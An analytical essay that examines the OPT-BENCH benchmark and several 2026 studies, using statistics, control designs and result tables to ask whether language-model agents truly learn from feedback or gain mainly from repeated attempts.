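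The other ten problems include finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, packing a bag of limited capacity, and colouring a network's nodes with as few colours as possible so that no two linked nodes match. OPT-BENCH describes all ten as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. However, one of them, minimum cut, is not NP-hard in its standard form, because fast exact methods exist. Each problem has five instances. A checking program either scores the answer or returns an error message such as "Node visited twice".

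OPT-BENCH does not let models solve such problems by writing a program, which is what a person would normally do and what models do in HeuriGym. The prompt in the 2025 version tells the model to output only the answer, without code or explanation, so that it has to plan the solution internally. The model's answers are compared with reference solutions from programs that use standard heuristics (methods that find good answers without guaranteeing the best one). Li and colleagues call these reference solutions a human expert baseline.

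### Draft, improve, debug

The harness, OPT-Agent, has three kinds of step:

1. A draft step asks for a new solution from scratch.
2. An improve step follows a solution that worked. The model sees earlier solutions with their scores and an analysis of each. On the Kaggle tasks, it must propose one specific change, small enough for its effect to be measurable.
3. A debug step follows a solution that failed. The model sees the faulty solution and the error message, and tries to repair it.

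These steps come from AIDE, but OPT-Agent handles history differently. AIDE usually returns to the best working solution in its tree, whatever happened in the last step, and condenses the history into a short summary of scores, settings and debugging hints. OPT-Agent chooses its next step based on whether the previous solution worked, and its prompt includes the accumulated code and results. The 2025 version of the paper lists this accumulated history as a limitation because it made prompts expensive and brought them close to the models' length limits.

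A published run by Gemini 2.0 Flash on the bicycle task shows the process working reasonably well. The metric is prediction error, so lower is better. The starting script built 100 small decision trees and had an error of 0.3044. Using 500 trees and other settings cut this to 0.2765, and a version with 700 trees reached 0.2710. The agent then tried to make training stop automatically once progress stalled, but the script crashed because of an invalid parameter. The first repair also crashed, because it used an undefined module name. The second repair worked, but the error was still 0.2710. Four versions had that error, and the best version in the run reached 0.2684.

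The same model was much less consistent on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, where the goal is to find the longest loop through a network that visits no node twice. One of its answers failed because nodes 5 and 6 are not linked. It later gave the same answer again, and another answer used the same missing link in the opposite direction. Its best loop visited 19 nodes and left out node 7. Li and colleagues use this run to argue that models discard a broken solution where a person would repair it locally. The repeated answer suggests that the model sometimes failed to use even the explicit information in the error message.

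### Four measures, one with a misleading name

The win count is the number of tasks on which the agent with history beats the memoryless baseline, which is the same model generating solutions without seeing earlier ones. A result of 18/2 means the agent with history won 18 tasks and the baseline won two. In the main results, the two numbers always add up to the number of tasks, although ties must be fairly common on problems with small whole-number scores, such as the number of colours. Li and colleagues don't explain how they count ties.

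The improvement rate measures the size of the difference. If αᵢ is the score with history on task i and βᵢ is the score of the baseline, then over n tasks

IR = (1/n) × (α₁/β₁ + α₂/β₂ + … + αₙ/βₙ)

A rate above 1 is supposed to mean that history helped. But 12 of the 20 Kaggle metrics measure error, so a better solution scores lower and the ratio falls below 1. The rate makes sense only if those ratios are inverted, which the definition doesn't include. A few extreme ratios can also dominate the average.

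The "expert gap" is

(score reached − starting score) / (expert score − starting score)

Despite the name, this measures the share of the gap that was closed, so higher is better. If an expert's error on the bicycle task were 0.2500, the run above would have closed (0.2684 − 0.3044) / (0.2500 − 0.3044) = 0.66 of the gap. On the NP-hard problems, a value of 1 means the answer is as good as the heuristic program's, which may not be optimal.

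The 2025 version defines the buggy rate as the share of tasks without any valid solution, while the 2026 version defines it as the share of invalid attempts. The published figures for the NP-hard problems fit the 2025 definition better. All but two of the 114 rates in the 2026 results are multiples of 0.02, as expected if each rate is a share of 50 tasks (ten problems with five instances each).

The difference matters because Li and colleagues treat a falling buggy rate as a sign that the agent is learning the rules. If the rate counts instances without a valid answer, it will tend to fall with more attempts, even for an agent that learns nothing. The memoryless baseline's rate does fall this way, for example from 0.80 with five steps to 0.58 with 20 for Qwen2.5-3B.

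### Results for 19 models

The table shows how many tasks each model won with history after 5, 10 and 20 steps, and how much of the gap it had closed after 20. Li and colleagues class the first ten models as proprietary, although the weights of the DeepSeek and Qwen models among them are public.

| Model | Kaggle wins of 20 (5, 10, 20 steps) | Kaggle gap closed | NP-hard wins of 10 (5, 10, 20 steps) | NP-hard gap closed with history | NP-hard gap closed without |
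|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13, 13, 18 | 0.61 | 5, 4, 4 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12, 14, 14 | 0.58 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 12, 14, 13 | 0.65 | 5, 6, 5 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13, 14, 14 | 0.53 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11, 12, 12 | 0.48 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14, 14, 14 | 0.53 | 8, 8, 7 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grok 3 | 12, 14, 15 | 0.63 | 5, 5, 6 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
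| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 12, 12, 11 | 0.60 | 6, 5, 5 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 12, 13, 14 | 0.62 | 6, 5, 5 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 12, 13, 13 | 0.60 | 6, 6, 6 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| InternLM3-8B | 8, 9, 10 | 0.30 | 4, 6, 6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8, 7, 6 | 0.15 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9, 7, 6 | 0.20 | 6, 7, 6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10, 11, 12 | 0.30 | 5, 5, 6 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
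| Qwen2.5-32B | 9, 10, 11 | 0.45 | 5, 5, 6 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15, 15, 15 | 0.45 | 5, 5, 4 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9, 10, 12 | 0.38 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10, 11, 12 | 0.54 | 5, 5, 6 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10, 11, 12 | 0.58 | 5, 4, 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to add GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and the Gemini 3 series, which newer models have since overtaken. Their conclusion that even the most advanced models fall short of experts applies only to the models in the table.

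The models that gained most from history did not produce the best final solutions. On the Kaggle tasks, o3-mini closed more of the gap than any other model, 0.65, but history helped it on only 13 tasks. History helped GPT-4o on 18 tasks and Qwen2.5-72B on 15, but they closed 0.61 and 0.45 of the gap. A model that already does well without history has less to gain from it, so a high final score is poor evidence that a model uses feedback well.

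### How strong is the evidence that history helps?

Li and colleagues take GPT-4o's 18 wins as confirmation that gains on the Kaggle tasks come from purposeful refinement rather than chance. A sign test can check this. If history made no difference, each task would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of at least w wins on n tasks would be

P = [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

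With 20 tasks, the probability of winning 14 or more by chance is 5.8%, and the probability of winning 15 or more is 2.1%. A model therefore needs 15 wins to pass the usual 5% threshold. After 20 steps, only GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Qwen2.5-72B had at least 15. Among 19 models, chance alone would produce 0.4 such results on average. GPT-4o's 18 wins would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 19 models tested.

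Adding up the wins gives a broader picture:

| Models | Kaggle tasks won with history (5, 10, 20 steps) | NP-hard problems won with history (5, 10, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| First ten in the table | 62%, 67%, 69% | 57%, 56%, 56% |
| Other nine | 49%, 51%, 53% | 51%, 54%, 58% |

All of the first ten models won more than half of the Kaggle tasks at every step count, and their lead over the baseline grew with more steps. This suggests that history helps stronger models on these tasks. The evidence is weaker than ten independent results would be, though, because every model worked on the same 20 tasks, some of which may favour an agent with history.

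It is also unclear how much the results would change if the experiment were repeated. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs and no margins of error, whereas Chan and colleagues ran every MLE-bench experiment at least three times. The closest thing to a repeat on the Kaggle tasks is a test of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.5, according to the 2025 version. At temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, GPT-4o won 13, 9 and 10 tasks, Grok 3 won 9, 11 and 8, and Qwen2.5-72B won 10, 11 and 11. None of these nine results reaches 15, although all three models reached it in the main experiment. Li and colleagues don't specify the number of steps for the temperature results, and shorter runs might explain part of the difference.

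Li and colleagues conclude from this test that the Kaggle tasks favour a temperature of 0, at which the model follows the feedback most strictly. GPT-4o and Grok 3 closed more of the gap at 0 (0.58 and 0.65) than at 0.8 (0.40 and 0.43), while Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed. But GPT-4o won at least as many tasks at 0.5 as at 0, whatever the number of steps. Li and colleagues also argue that a temperature of 0.8 makes models break the rules more often on the NP-hard problems. Their figures don't support this, since GPT-4o's buggy rate was 0.18 at both 0.2 and 0.8, and Grok 3's fell from 0.12 to zero.

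The results of the two versions of the benchmark also differ. With 20 steps on the NP-hard problems, o3-mini had eight wins out of ten in the 2025 version and five in the 2026 version, GPT-4.1 went from seven to four, and GPT-4o went from two to four. Differences of this size are about what one would expect from chance. The 2025 version concluded that history consistently improved results on both kinds of task, while the 2026 version concluded that its benefit is often limited on the NP-hard problems.

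Some figures may also contain copying errors. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking and Qwen3-235B-Instruct have the same improvement rates on the Kaggle tasks at all three step counts (1.13, 1.18 and 1.03). In the temperature test, Qwen2.5-72B's wins at 0.8 fell from 15 in the 2025 version to 11 in the 2026 version, but its improvement rate stayed at 1.11.

### A baseline that seems to get worse

The 2025 version compares each agent with both its starting script and the memoryless baseline. Between 5 and 20 steps, GPT-4o's improvement rate rose from 1.21 to 1.26 over the starting script and from 1.28 to 1.89 over the baseline. Since GPT-4o's own solutions improved so little, most of the rise over the baseline probably came from worse baseline results on some tasks.

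Neither version specifies whether the baseline's score comes from its best attempt or its last one. More attempts can't lower a score taken from the best attempt. But if the score comes from the last attempt, a bad final guess can lower it, and some of the wins may reflect this rather than any use of feedback.

The baseline also did worse than the starting script on at least one task. Otherwise, GPT-4o's average rate over the baseline could not have been higher than its rate over the script. An agent that could fall back on the starting script would never do worse than it.

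In another experiment, three models wrote their own first solution instead of starting from the supplied script. With 20 steps, using history gave GPT-4o and Grok 3 each 11 wins and four losses, and Qwen2.5-72B eight wins and seven losses. The solutions were often better than those based on the supplied script. On average, GPT-4o's scores were 1.41 times as good, Grok 3's 1.42 times and Qwen2.5-72B's 1.12 times. However, starting from the models' own drafts also led to more failures.

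One explanation is that the prompts restrict an agent that improves the supplied script. It can change only the model, the optimiser and the settings, and can adjust the features only for compatibility. An agent that starts from scratch can choose a different approach. The starting solution affects how far an agent gets, as in the experiments by Nie and colleagues, and here it may also limit how much the feedback helps.

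### What happened on the NP-hard problems

With only ten problems, a model needs nine wins to pass the sign test, and no model had that many at any number of steps. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the 19 models, had the most wins, with eight. The larger Qwen2.5 models had fewer, with six for each of the three middle sizes and four for the largest.

This doesn't fit Li and colleagues' claim that stronger models are better at using feedback, which they call a "Scaling Law of Self-Improvement". Qwen2.5-3B also benefited from history more than most models did, although they argue that history is ineffective for small models because these rarely produce a valid answer to build on. After 20 steps, history had lowered the model's buggy rate from 0.58 to 0.38 and raised the gap closed from 0.14 to 0.21. A model that often breaks the rules can gain a lot from seeing an earlier answer that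 obeys them, while a stronger model has the harder task of finding a better answer.

The claim fits the Kaggle tasks better. After 20 steps, the five Qwen2.5 models, in order of size, won 6, 6, 12, 11 and 15 tasks. But the three smaller Qwen3 models, with 8, 30 and 32 billion parameters, won 12 each.

GPT-4o is the main example of the difficulty with NP-hard problems, and history does seem to have hurt its results. It closed 0.47 of the gap when it had its history and 0.54 when it didn't. But after 20 steps, 15 of the 19 models closed more of the gap with history, two closed the same amount, and only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 closed less. The average gain from history was about 0.03, which is too small to mean much for any single model but suggests that history helped a little overall.

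The difference between the two kinds of task is smaller across all 19 models than for GPT-4o alone. Models did better with history in 62% of comparisons on the Kaggle tasks and 57% on the NP-hard problems after 20 steps. Nearly all of this difference comes from the first ten models. The other nine benefited slightly more from history on the NP-hard problems than on the Kaggle tasks.

Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the feedback. A Kaggle score changes gradually, so a model can use it to find better settings, while a message such as "Invalid Cycle" doesn't indicate which changes would help. This is plausible, but the two kinds of task also differ in how the model works. On the Kaggle tasks, it writes a plan of three to five sentences and then a program that does the calculations, whereas on the NP-hard problems it has to produce the whole answer at once. Letting the models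 write programs for the NP-hard problems, with the same error messages, could separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of working without tools.

The ban on explanations may also exaggerate the advantage of reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer. A reasoning model can still do its working before it gives the bare answer, but an ordinary model that follows the instruction can't. Qwen3-235B comes in both forms. On the NP-hard problems, the reasoning form closed 0.76 of the gap and the ordinary form 0.57. On the Kaggle tasks, where both could write a plan, the figures were 0.62 and 0.60. Reasoning still clearly helps a model find valid answers to NP-hard problems, and the three models identified as reasoning models, including o3-mini, never failed to produce one.

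None of these three gained much from more steps. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, for example, closed 0.76 of the gap in five steps and 0.79 in 20. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training may discourage long exploration. Another possibility is that the models find most of the improvements they can make in the first few attempts.

On the Kaggle tasks, longer runs helped weaker models at least as much as stronger ones, although Li and colleagues write that weaker models level off early. Between 5 and 20 steps, the average gap closed rose by 0.12 for the first ten models and 0.16 for the other nine. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 0.18 to 0.58. Extra attempts can raise a score even if the agent ignores its feedback, so these gains alone don't show that the weaker models learned more.

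### The feedback and the final score share data

On the Kaggle tasks, the feedback comes from what Li and colleagues call a hold-out test set, and they prompt the agent to improve its performance on the test dataset. They describe no separate data for the final score, and neither does the 2025 version, though it mentions a validation set once. The agent therefore seems to see, after every attempt, the same score that will decide its result.

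AIDE chooses its solution using one score and is graded on another, both on MLE-bench and in its developers' own tests. In those tests, Jiang and colleagues graded its predictions on data whose answers it never saw. According to *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of machine-learning experiments, AIDE chooses what to submit by validation score.

Without a hidden test, an agent can raise its score by fitting peculiarities of the test data. This probably inflates the gap closed on the Kaggle tasks, since the human competitors' final scores came from data they could not see. It may also give the agent with history extra wins, because the memoryless baseline can't adjust its next attempt to the last score. The effect may be small with at most 20 attempts, but it can't be measured from the published results. The NP-hard problems don't have this weakness, because the length of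 a valid route doesn't depend on test data.

### How the benchmark compares itself with others

Li and colleagues contrast OPT-BENCH with SWE-bench, AlgoTune and MLE-bench in a table of their own. It puts SWE-bench and AlgoTune in one column and gives their feedback signal as "Unit tests (pass/fail)". For MLE-bench, the signal is "Leaderboard score". These labels mix up what an agent learns during a run with how the benchmark grades it at the end:

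| Benchmark | Feedback according to Li and colleagues | What the agent can read during a run | What decides the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | unit tests, pass or fail | output from programs and tests it runs itself | whether the hidden tests pass |
| AlgoTune | unit tests, pass or fail | correctness, runtime and profile of its code | speedup over a library |
| MLE-bench | leaderboard score | whether its file is valid, and its own validation scores | medal, based on the leaderboard |
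| OPT-BENCH, Kaggle tasks | scalar metric and error traces | scores and error messages | apparently the same scores |
| OPT-BENCH, NP-hard problems | objective and constraint checks | the answer's score or the broken rule | the answer's score |

The label "pass/fail" fits SWE-bench fairly well but not AlgoTune, which scores a correct program higher the faster it runs. *RL4RLA* (2026), a paper on discovering algorithms for linear algebra, compared its own method with AlgoTune's agent, which it ran on five tasks for 20 iterations each, the same number as in the longest OPT-BENCH runs. Each time, the agent ended up with a faster conventional solver from a standard library rather than a new kind of algorithm. This supports describing AlgoTune's goal as code efficiency, but the agent was clearly using more feedback than a pass or a fail.

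The label for MLE-bench is wrong in a different way, because it describes the final grade, which the agent never sees during a run. The 2025 version of OPT-BENCH had a different comparison table, which marked both MLE-bench and OPT-BENCH as tests of iterative optimisation.

An agent that attempts MLE-bench in AIDE also drafts, improves and debugs programs using scores and error traces, though it has to calculate the scores itself. So on machine-learning tasks, OPT-BENCH mainly adds the second run, without history.

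## Telling the use of feedback apart from repeated guessing

OPT-BENCH runs the same agent with and without its history, but most benchmarks don't. They often plot the agent's best-so-far score, which is the highest score any attempt has reached by that point in the run. This curve can't fall, and it will rise for any agent whose attempts vary, including one that never reads its feedback.

### New records without learning

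Suppose an agent makes independent attempts whose scores all come from one continuous distribution, so that ties don't occur. Each of the first t attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so the latest one sets a new record with probability 1/t. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records in n attempts is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

or about 2.9 for 10 attempts, 5.2 for 100 and 6.8 for 500. The curve climbs quickly at first and then in rarer steps, much as if the agent had made rapid early progress and then worked its way to a few late breakthroughs.

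*Frontier-Eng* reports a very similar pattern in an agent that did receive feedback. GPT-OSS-120B worked on all 47 engineering tasks in OpenEvolve for 500 steps each, and the frequency of improvements fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the step number. Most improvements came in about the first 30 steps, and the median task had seven in total. With 500 independent random draws, there would be 6.8 new best results on average, 59% of them in the first 30 draws. This counts the first draw as a new best, which is reasonable if the starting solution is easy to beat. The comparison with random draws is inferred from the paper's figures and is not one of its findings.

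The agent may still have learned something despite this match. *Frontier-Eng* fixed the exponent of its curve at −1 instead of estimating it, so the true rate of decline may be somewhat different. Ties and infeasible attempts make records rarer than 1/t, so pure guessing might have produced fewer than seven records on these tasks. An agent that learns steadily while the remaining improvements get harder to find could also slow down at this rate. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same model for 500 attempts per task without its history.

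### Why the size of the gains proves little either

*Frontier-Eng* also found that the size of the k-th improvement on a task falls roughly as 1/k. Independent attempts can produce this pattern too, or many others, depending on how quickly high scores become rare.

| Share of attempts that score above x | Average size of successive gains |
|---|---|
| 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1 | each half as large as the last |
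| exp(−eˣ) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on |
| e⁻ˣ, for x above 0 | all the same |
| 1/x², for x above 1 | each twice as large as the last |

If scores spread evenly up to a hard limit, a new record lands on average halfway between the old record and the limit, so the average gain halves each time. With an exponential tail (e⁻ˣ), the average gain is the same however high the old record was. With a heavy tail such as 1/x², late records bring the largest gains.

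The tail exp(−eˣ) lies between the hard limit and the exponential tail, and it reproduces the 1/k pattern exactly. Scores with this tail are logarithms of draws from the exponential distribution. The k-th record among those draws averages k, so the logarithms of the records grow more and more slowly. We therefore can't conclude from shrinking gains that an agent is running out of ideas, or from a large late jump that it has understood something.

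### Four controls

To test whether an agent uses feedback, researchers have to compare it with something that gets the same chances but can't learn in the same way. They use four such controls.

| Control | How it works | What a gap between it and the agent measures |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless baseline | the same model makes the same number of attempts without its history | the joint effect of seeing earlier attempts and their feedback |
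| Best-of-k at equal budget | the model makes k independent attempts, and the usual selection rule picks one | what the agent adds to luck and selection |
| Feedback withheld or reduced | the agent sees its earlier attempts but gets less feedback, none, or false feedback | the value of the information in the feedback |
| Conventional search | a standard optimisation algorithm proposes solutions to the same evaluator | what the language model adds to an algorithm that has only the scores |

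A memoryless baseline and best-of-k can be calculated from the same attempts. The baseline shows the average quality of attempts at each point in a run, which stays flat because no attempt uses information from earlier ones. If an agent's tenth attempt is better on average than its first, that is evidence of learning, which a best-so-far curve can't provide. Best-of-k compares end results. If each attempt has a 20% chance of solving a task, five independent attempts solve it 67% of the time, so an agent with five attempts has to exceed that rate to show that its revisions helped.

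Comparing runs with and without feedback separates the effect of the feedback's information from the effect of rereading old work. But a model that sees its history without feedback may stop making new guesses, and it is then easier to beat than fresh independent attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), models could keep submitting answers until they repeated themselves or ran out of tokens. Without feedback, 92.1% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and 94.2% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, ended with a repeated answer. When models received a score after each submission, the figures were 31.0% and 30.3%, and most of the other runs reached a correct answer.

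False feedback can help separate the use of feedback from repeated guessing. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a model writes test inputs meant to expose faults in programs, and in later rounds it reads which faults its earlier inputs detected. A placebo version uses the same prompt template, number of rounds and length of history, but matches inputs with faults at random. The study also includes a third group that uses independent resampling, which matters because false feedback might worsen results and make real feedback look more useful than it is.

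*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) used conventional search as a control. Three language models looked for the lowest points of unknown functions, with 50 trials each, given only the allowed range and the results of their earlier trials. The main comparison was with CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that draws points from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. On functions with many good low points, the models beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 problems on average. On problems based on physical systems, where good solutions are isolated, they beat it on 40 of 100, and on five-dimensional test functions, 13 of 48.

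The models responded to their scores. When Redko and colleagues gave them ten random points and asked for more, the next proposal was always closest to the best point so far. They lost because they explored too little of the rest of the range. A win over a conventional algorithm would be harder to interpret, since a language model can win with a good first guess, made before it receives any feedback.

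### The control can reverse the conclusion

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) applied several of these controls to 378 short Python problems. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, had up to eight retries on each problem they failed. The table shows the share they eventually solved.

| What the model saw before a retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
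| only the original problem | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| the same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the problems at its first attempt. Test output seems to add 12.2 percentage points to that figure, but the result is 6.1 points lower than with blind retries. For all three models, giving test output made no detectable difference compared with only telling the model that it had failed.

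Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model shown its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% of blind retries. The loss was smaller for models with better first attempts, and for the 7B model all four conditions were statistically tied. The same trend appeared in a second family of small models. All of these models are far weaker than the ones in current agents. The trend suggests the loss would fade for stronger models, but it doesn't show whether test output would start to help them.

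### What counts as an equal budget

A comparison can give each method the same budget of attempts, tokens, money or time, and the choice may favour one method. An agent that rereads its history needs longer prompts. In Verma's experiment, the 1.5B model wrote about 63,000 tokens with blind retries, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with written diagnoses, so blind retries would have led by more at equal tokens. Independent attempts can also run in parallel, while each revision has to wait for the previous one.

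In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured each method's budget in whatever resource limited that kind of work. On nine open mathematical problems, each method could spend $20 on model calls. Where evaluations used the most resources, the budget was a number of evaluations, and in Kaggle competitions it was 24 hours. On the mathematical problems, independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A simple sequential method, which shows the model a few earlier programs that ran, did at least as well on six. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

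Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. If one method counts only programs that run and another counts every draft, their totals aren't comparable. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* addresses this with an extra analysis that keeps equal numbers of valid candidates from the real and the placebo feedback.

A fair comparison between using feedback and repeated guessing needs the same prompt and selection method for both, as well as the same budget. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. MLE-bench's repeated attempts looked better than one long run partly because the best attempt was chosen by its hidden grade.

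### Sampling matches an agent on constraint models

A constraint model describes a planning problem to a solver, a program that searches for the best plan within the rules. Even when two models of the same problem are both correct, the solver can find much better plans in the same time with one than with the other. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) had an agent rewrite the models for 15 problems, such as scheduling jobs and planning round trips.

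The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in a loop:

1. It wrote an alternative model, and the solver ran it on three training instances for up to 20 seconds each.
2. A validation function inserted each solution into the original model to check that it obeyed the original rules, then compared its quality with the original model's result.
3. If the new model failed, the agent diagnosed the fault and tried again. It continued until it had five valid models and submitted the one it considered best.

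For the final test, Voboril and Szeider used ten new instances of each problem, 150 in all, and counted how often the submitted model led to a better solution than the original did. For comparison, they had the same language model write candidates independently and used the same validation function to pick the best valid one.

| Method | Instances improved, of 150 |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 64 |
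| Best of 5 | 101 |
| Best of 10 | 110 |
| Best of 20 | 106 |
| Agent, average of ten runs | 102.8 |
| Best of 20, chosen by the test results | 128 |

The agent's loop produced almost 39 more improved instances than the single candidate, but using five independent candidates instead of one accounts for 37 of them. The remaining difference of 1.8 is well within the agent's own variation (standard deviation 6.4). The comparison also favored the agent, because it needed a median of six attempts to get its five valid models and could run other code in between.

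The agent's records still contain episodes that look like learning. In one run, it dropped a rule it considered redundant, and the validation function rejected the model. The agent later returned to the idea and added a condition that made it valid. But the language model rarely needed such repairs, since most of its candidates were valid. Voboril and Szeider expect repair to help on harder problems. If only one candidate in twenty were valid, for example, a batch of twenty would contain no valid model 36% of the time.

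Better selection among candidates may help more here than better revision. Selecting from the same twenty candidates based on the test results improved 128 instances, while selecting based on three training instances improved 106. Nobody can use the test results in practice, but the gap suggests that more training instances might have helped more than another round of feedback.

### An inconclusive experiment on SWE-bench Lite

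Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, varied the feedback on real software faults. An agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite. From the second round on, it worked under one of three conditions:

- it saw nothing of its earlier work
- it saw its previous patch
- it saw its previous patch and a list of the target tests that still failed

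With two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and five runs per task, this came to 1,650 runs.

The type of feedback had no detectable effect (p = 0.61). Sonnet solved 85–89% of tasks and Haiku 44–49%, depending on the condition, where a task counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues required every test to pass, as SWE-bench does, the rates fell to 71–75% for Sonnet and 29–38% for Haiku, and the order of Haiku's three conditions reversed. A real effect would probably not reverse when the threshold changed.

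However, the experiment had only 11% statistical power, so it would miss the effect it was designed to detect about nine times in ten. Reaching the usual 80% would take seven to nine times as many tasks, or 385 to 495, and SWE-bench Lite has only 300. The result is therefore compatible with feedback that helps, does nothing or does some harm.

Sonnet's strong first attempts left it little room to improve. Of the 275 Sonnet runs in the round-by-round analysis, 113 could still improve after the first round and only 49 by the last. Among runs that could still improve, the later rounds raised the score 42%, 36% and 22% of the time, compared with 16%, 7% and 9% for Haiku. The easier tasks drop out as the agent solves them, so the decline doesn't show that revision stops working. Repeated guessing would produce the same decline.

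A null result is more informative when its margin of error is narrow. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model adjusted both a prediction model and the strategy for choosing which laboratory measurements to make next. Repeated feedback changed the main ranking measure, a transformed correlation, by −0.011 compared with a single recommendation, with a 95% interval of −0.028 to +0.007. The interval rules out all but a very small benefit on that measure, but the paper doesn't claim that the two methods are equivalent.

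### Five attempts with and without tests

Harness evolution, as in *Meta-Harness*, faces the same problem of attribution. Every round gives the model another go at the tasks, so a better result may come from the new harness or from the extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four ways to spend five attempts on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1:

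- parallel sampling makes five independent attempts
- sequential refinement bases each attempt on an analysis of the previous one
- harness evolution rewrites one harness for the whole set of tasks
- harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task

The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without tests, each method had to submit a single answer. With tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

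| Method | Tasks solved without tests | Tasks solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the initial harness, which solved 68.2% of tasks. With tests, it still did worse than five independent attempts. Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark, using 45 tasks to evolve the harness, 10 to choose a version and 34 to grade it. On those 34 tasks, the evolved and initial harnesses both scored 63.2%, so the gains on the tasks used for evolution didn't carry over.

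Some of the clearest evidence that feedback can beat resampling comes from sequential refinement, in which the agent learns whether its last attempt passed before it tries again. With the same number of attempts, sequential refinement solved more tasks than parallel sampling for all three models: 90.4% against 84.8% for Opus, 93.3% against 87.1% for GPT-5.4, and 77.6% against 74.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Both methods used the tests to recognise a success, so selection can't explain the difference. The average lead of 5.1 points amounts to between four and five tasks, averaged over two runs.

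Without tests, parallel sampling did better than sequential refinement. The agent had only its own opinion of its earlier work, which may have led it to build on mistakes. But the final answer was also selected differently in this case. The model chose among its five parallel attempts, whereas sequential refinement always submitted the last one.

Rewriting the harness did help in games with detailed feedback. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 with harness scaling and 43.3 with sequential refinement. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2 with harness scaling and 21.1 with sequential refinement. Both methods had 2,000 actions per game. The agents wrote tools for themselves, such as one that compares two frames of a game. On five longer games from EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9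 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Harness scaling did worse than sequential refinement in three of the ten comparisons on these games.

Sequential refinement also received the feedback in these games, so the results show that storing lessons and tools in the harness can be a better use of feedback than improving the next attempt directly. Wang and colleagues didn't run parallel sampling on the games, so the results don't show how much either method gained over repeated guessing.

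### Where a blind attempt rarely works

Feedback also made a large difference in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) had a language model design the reward, either once or in several rounds with diagnostic feedback from short training runs. In DoorKey, a puzzle in which the program has to find a key and open a door, the program reached 97.6% with a reward designed in several rounds, 57.9% with a reward designed once and the same total amount of training, and 4.7% without a designed reward. In KeyCorridor, a similar puzzle, the figures were 86.7%, 54.8% and 12.9%.

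These gaps are far too large to be noise, and extra training can't explain them. But the control had only one design, while the iterative method could try several. A best-of-k control that used the same short training runs to choose among several independent designs would show how much of the gain came from reading the diagnostics. The benefit also depended on the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, longer training without a designed reward scored 882, compared with 525 for repeated design.

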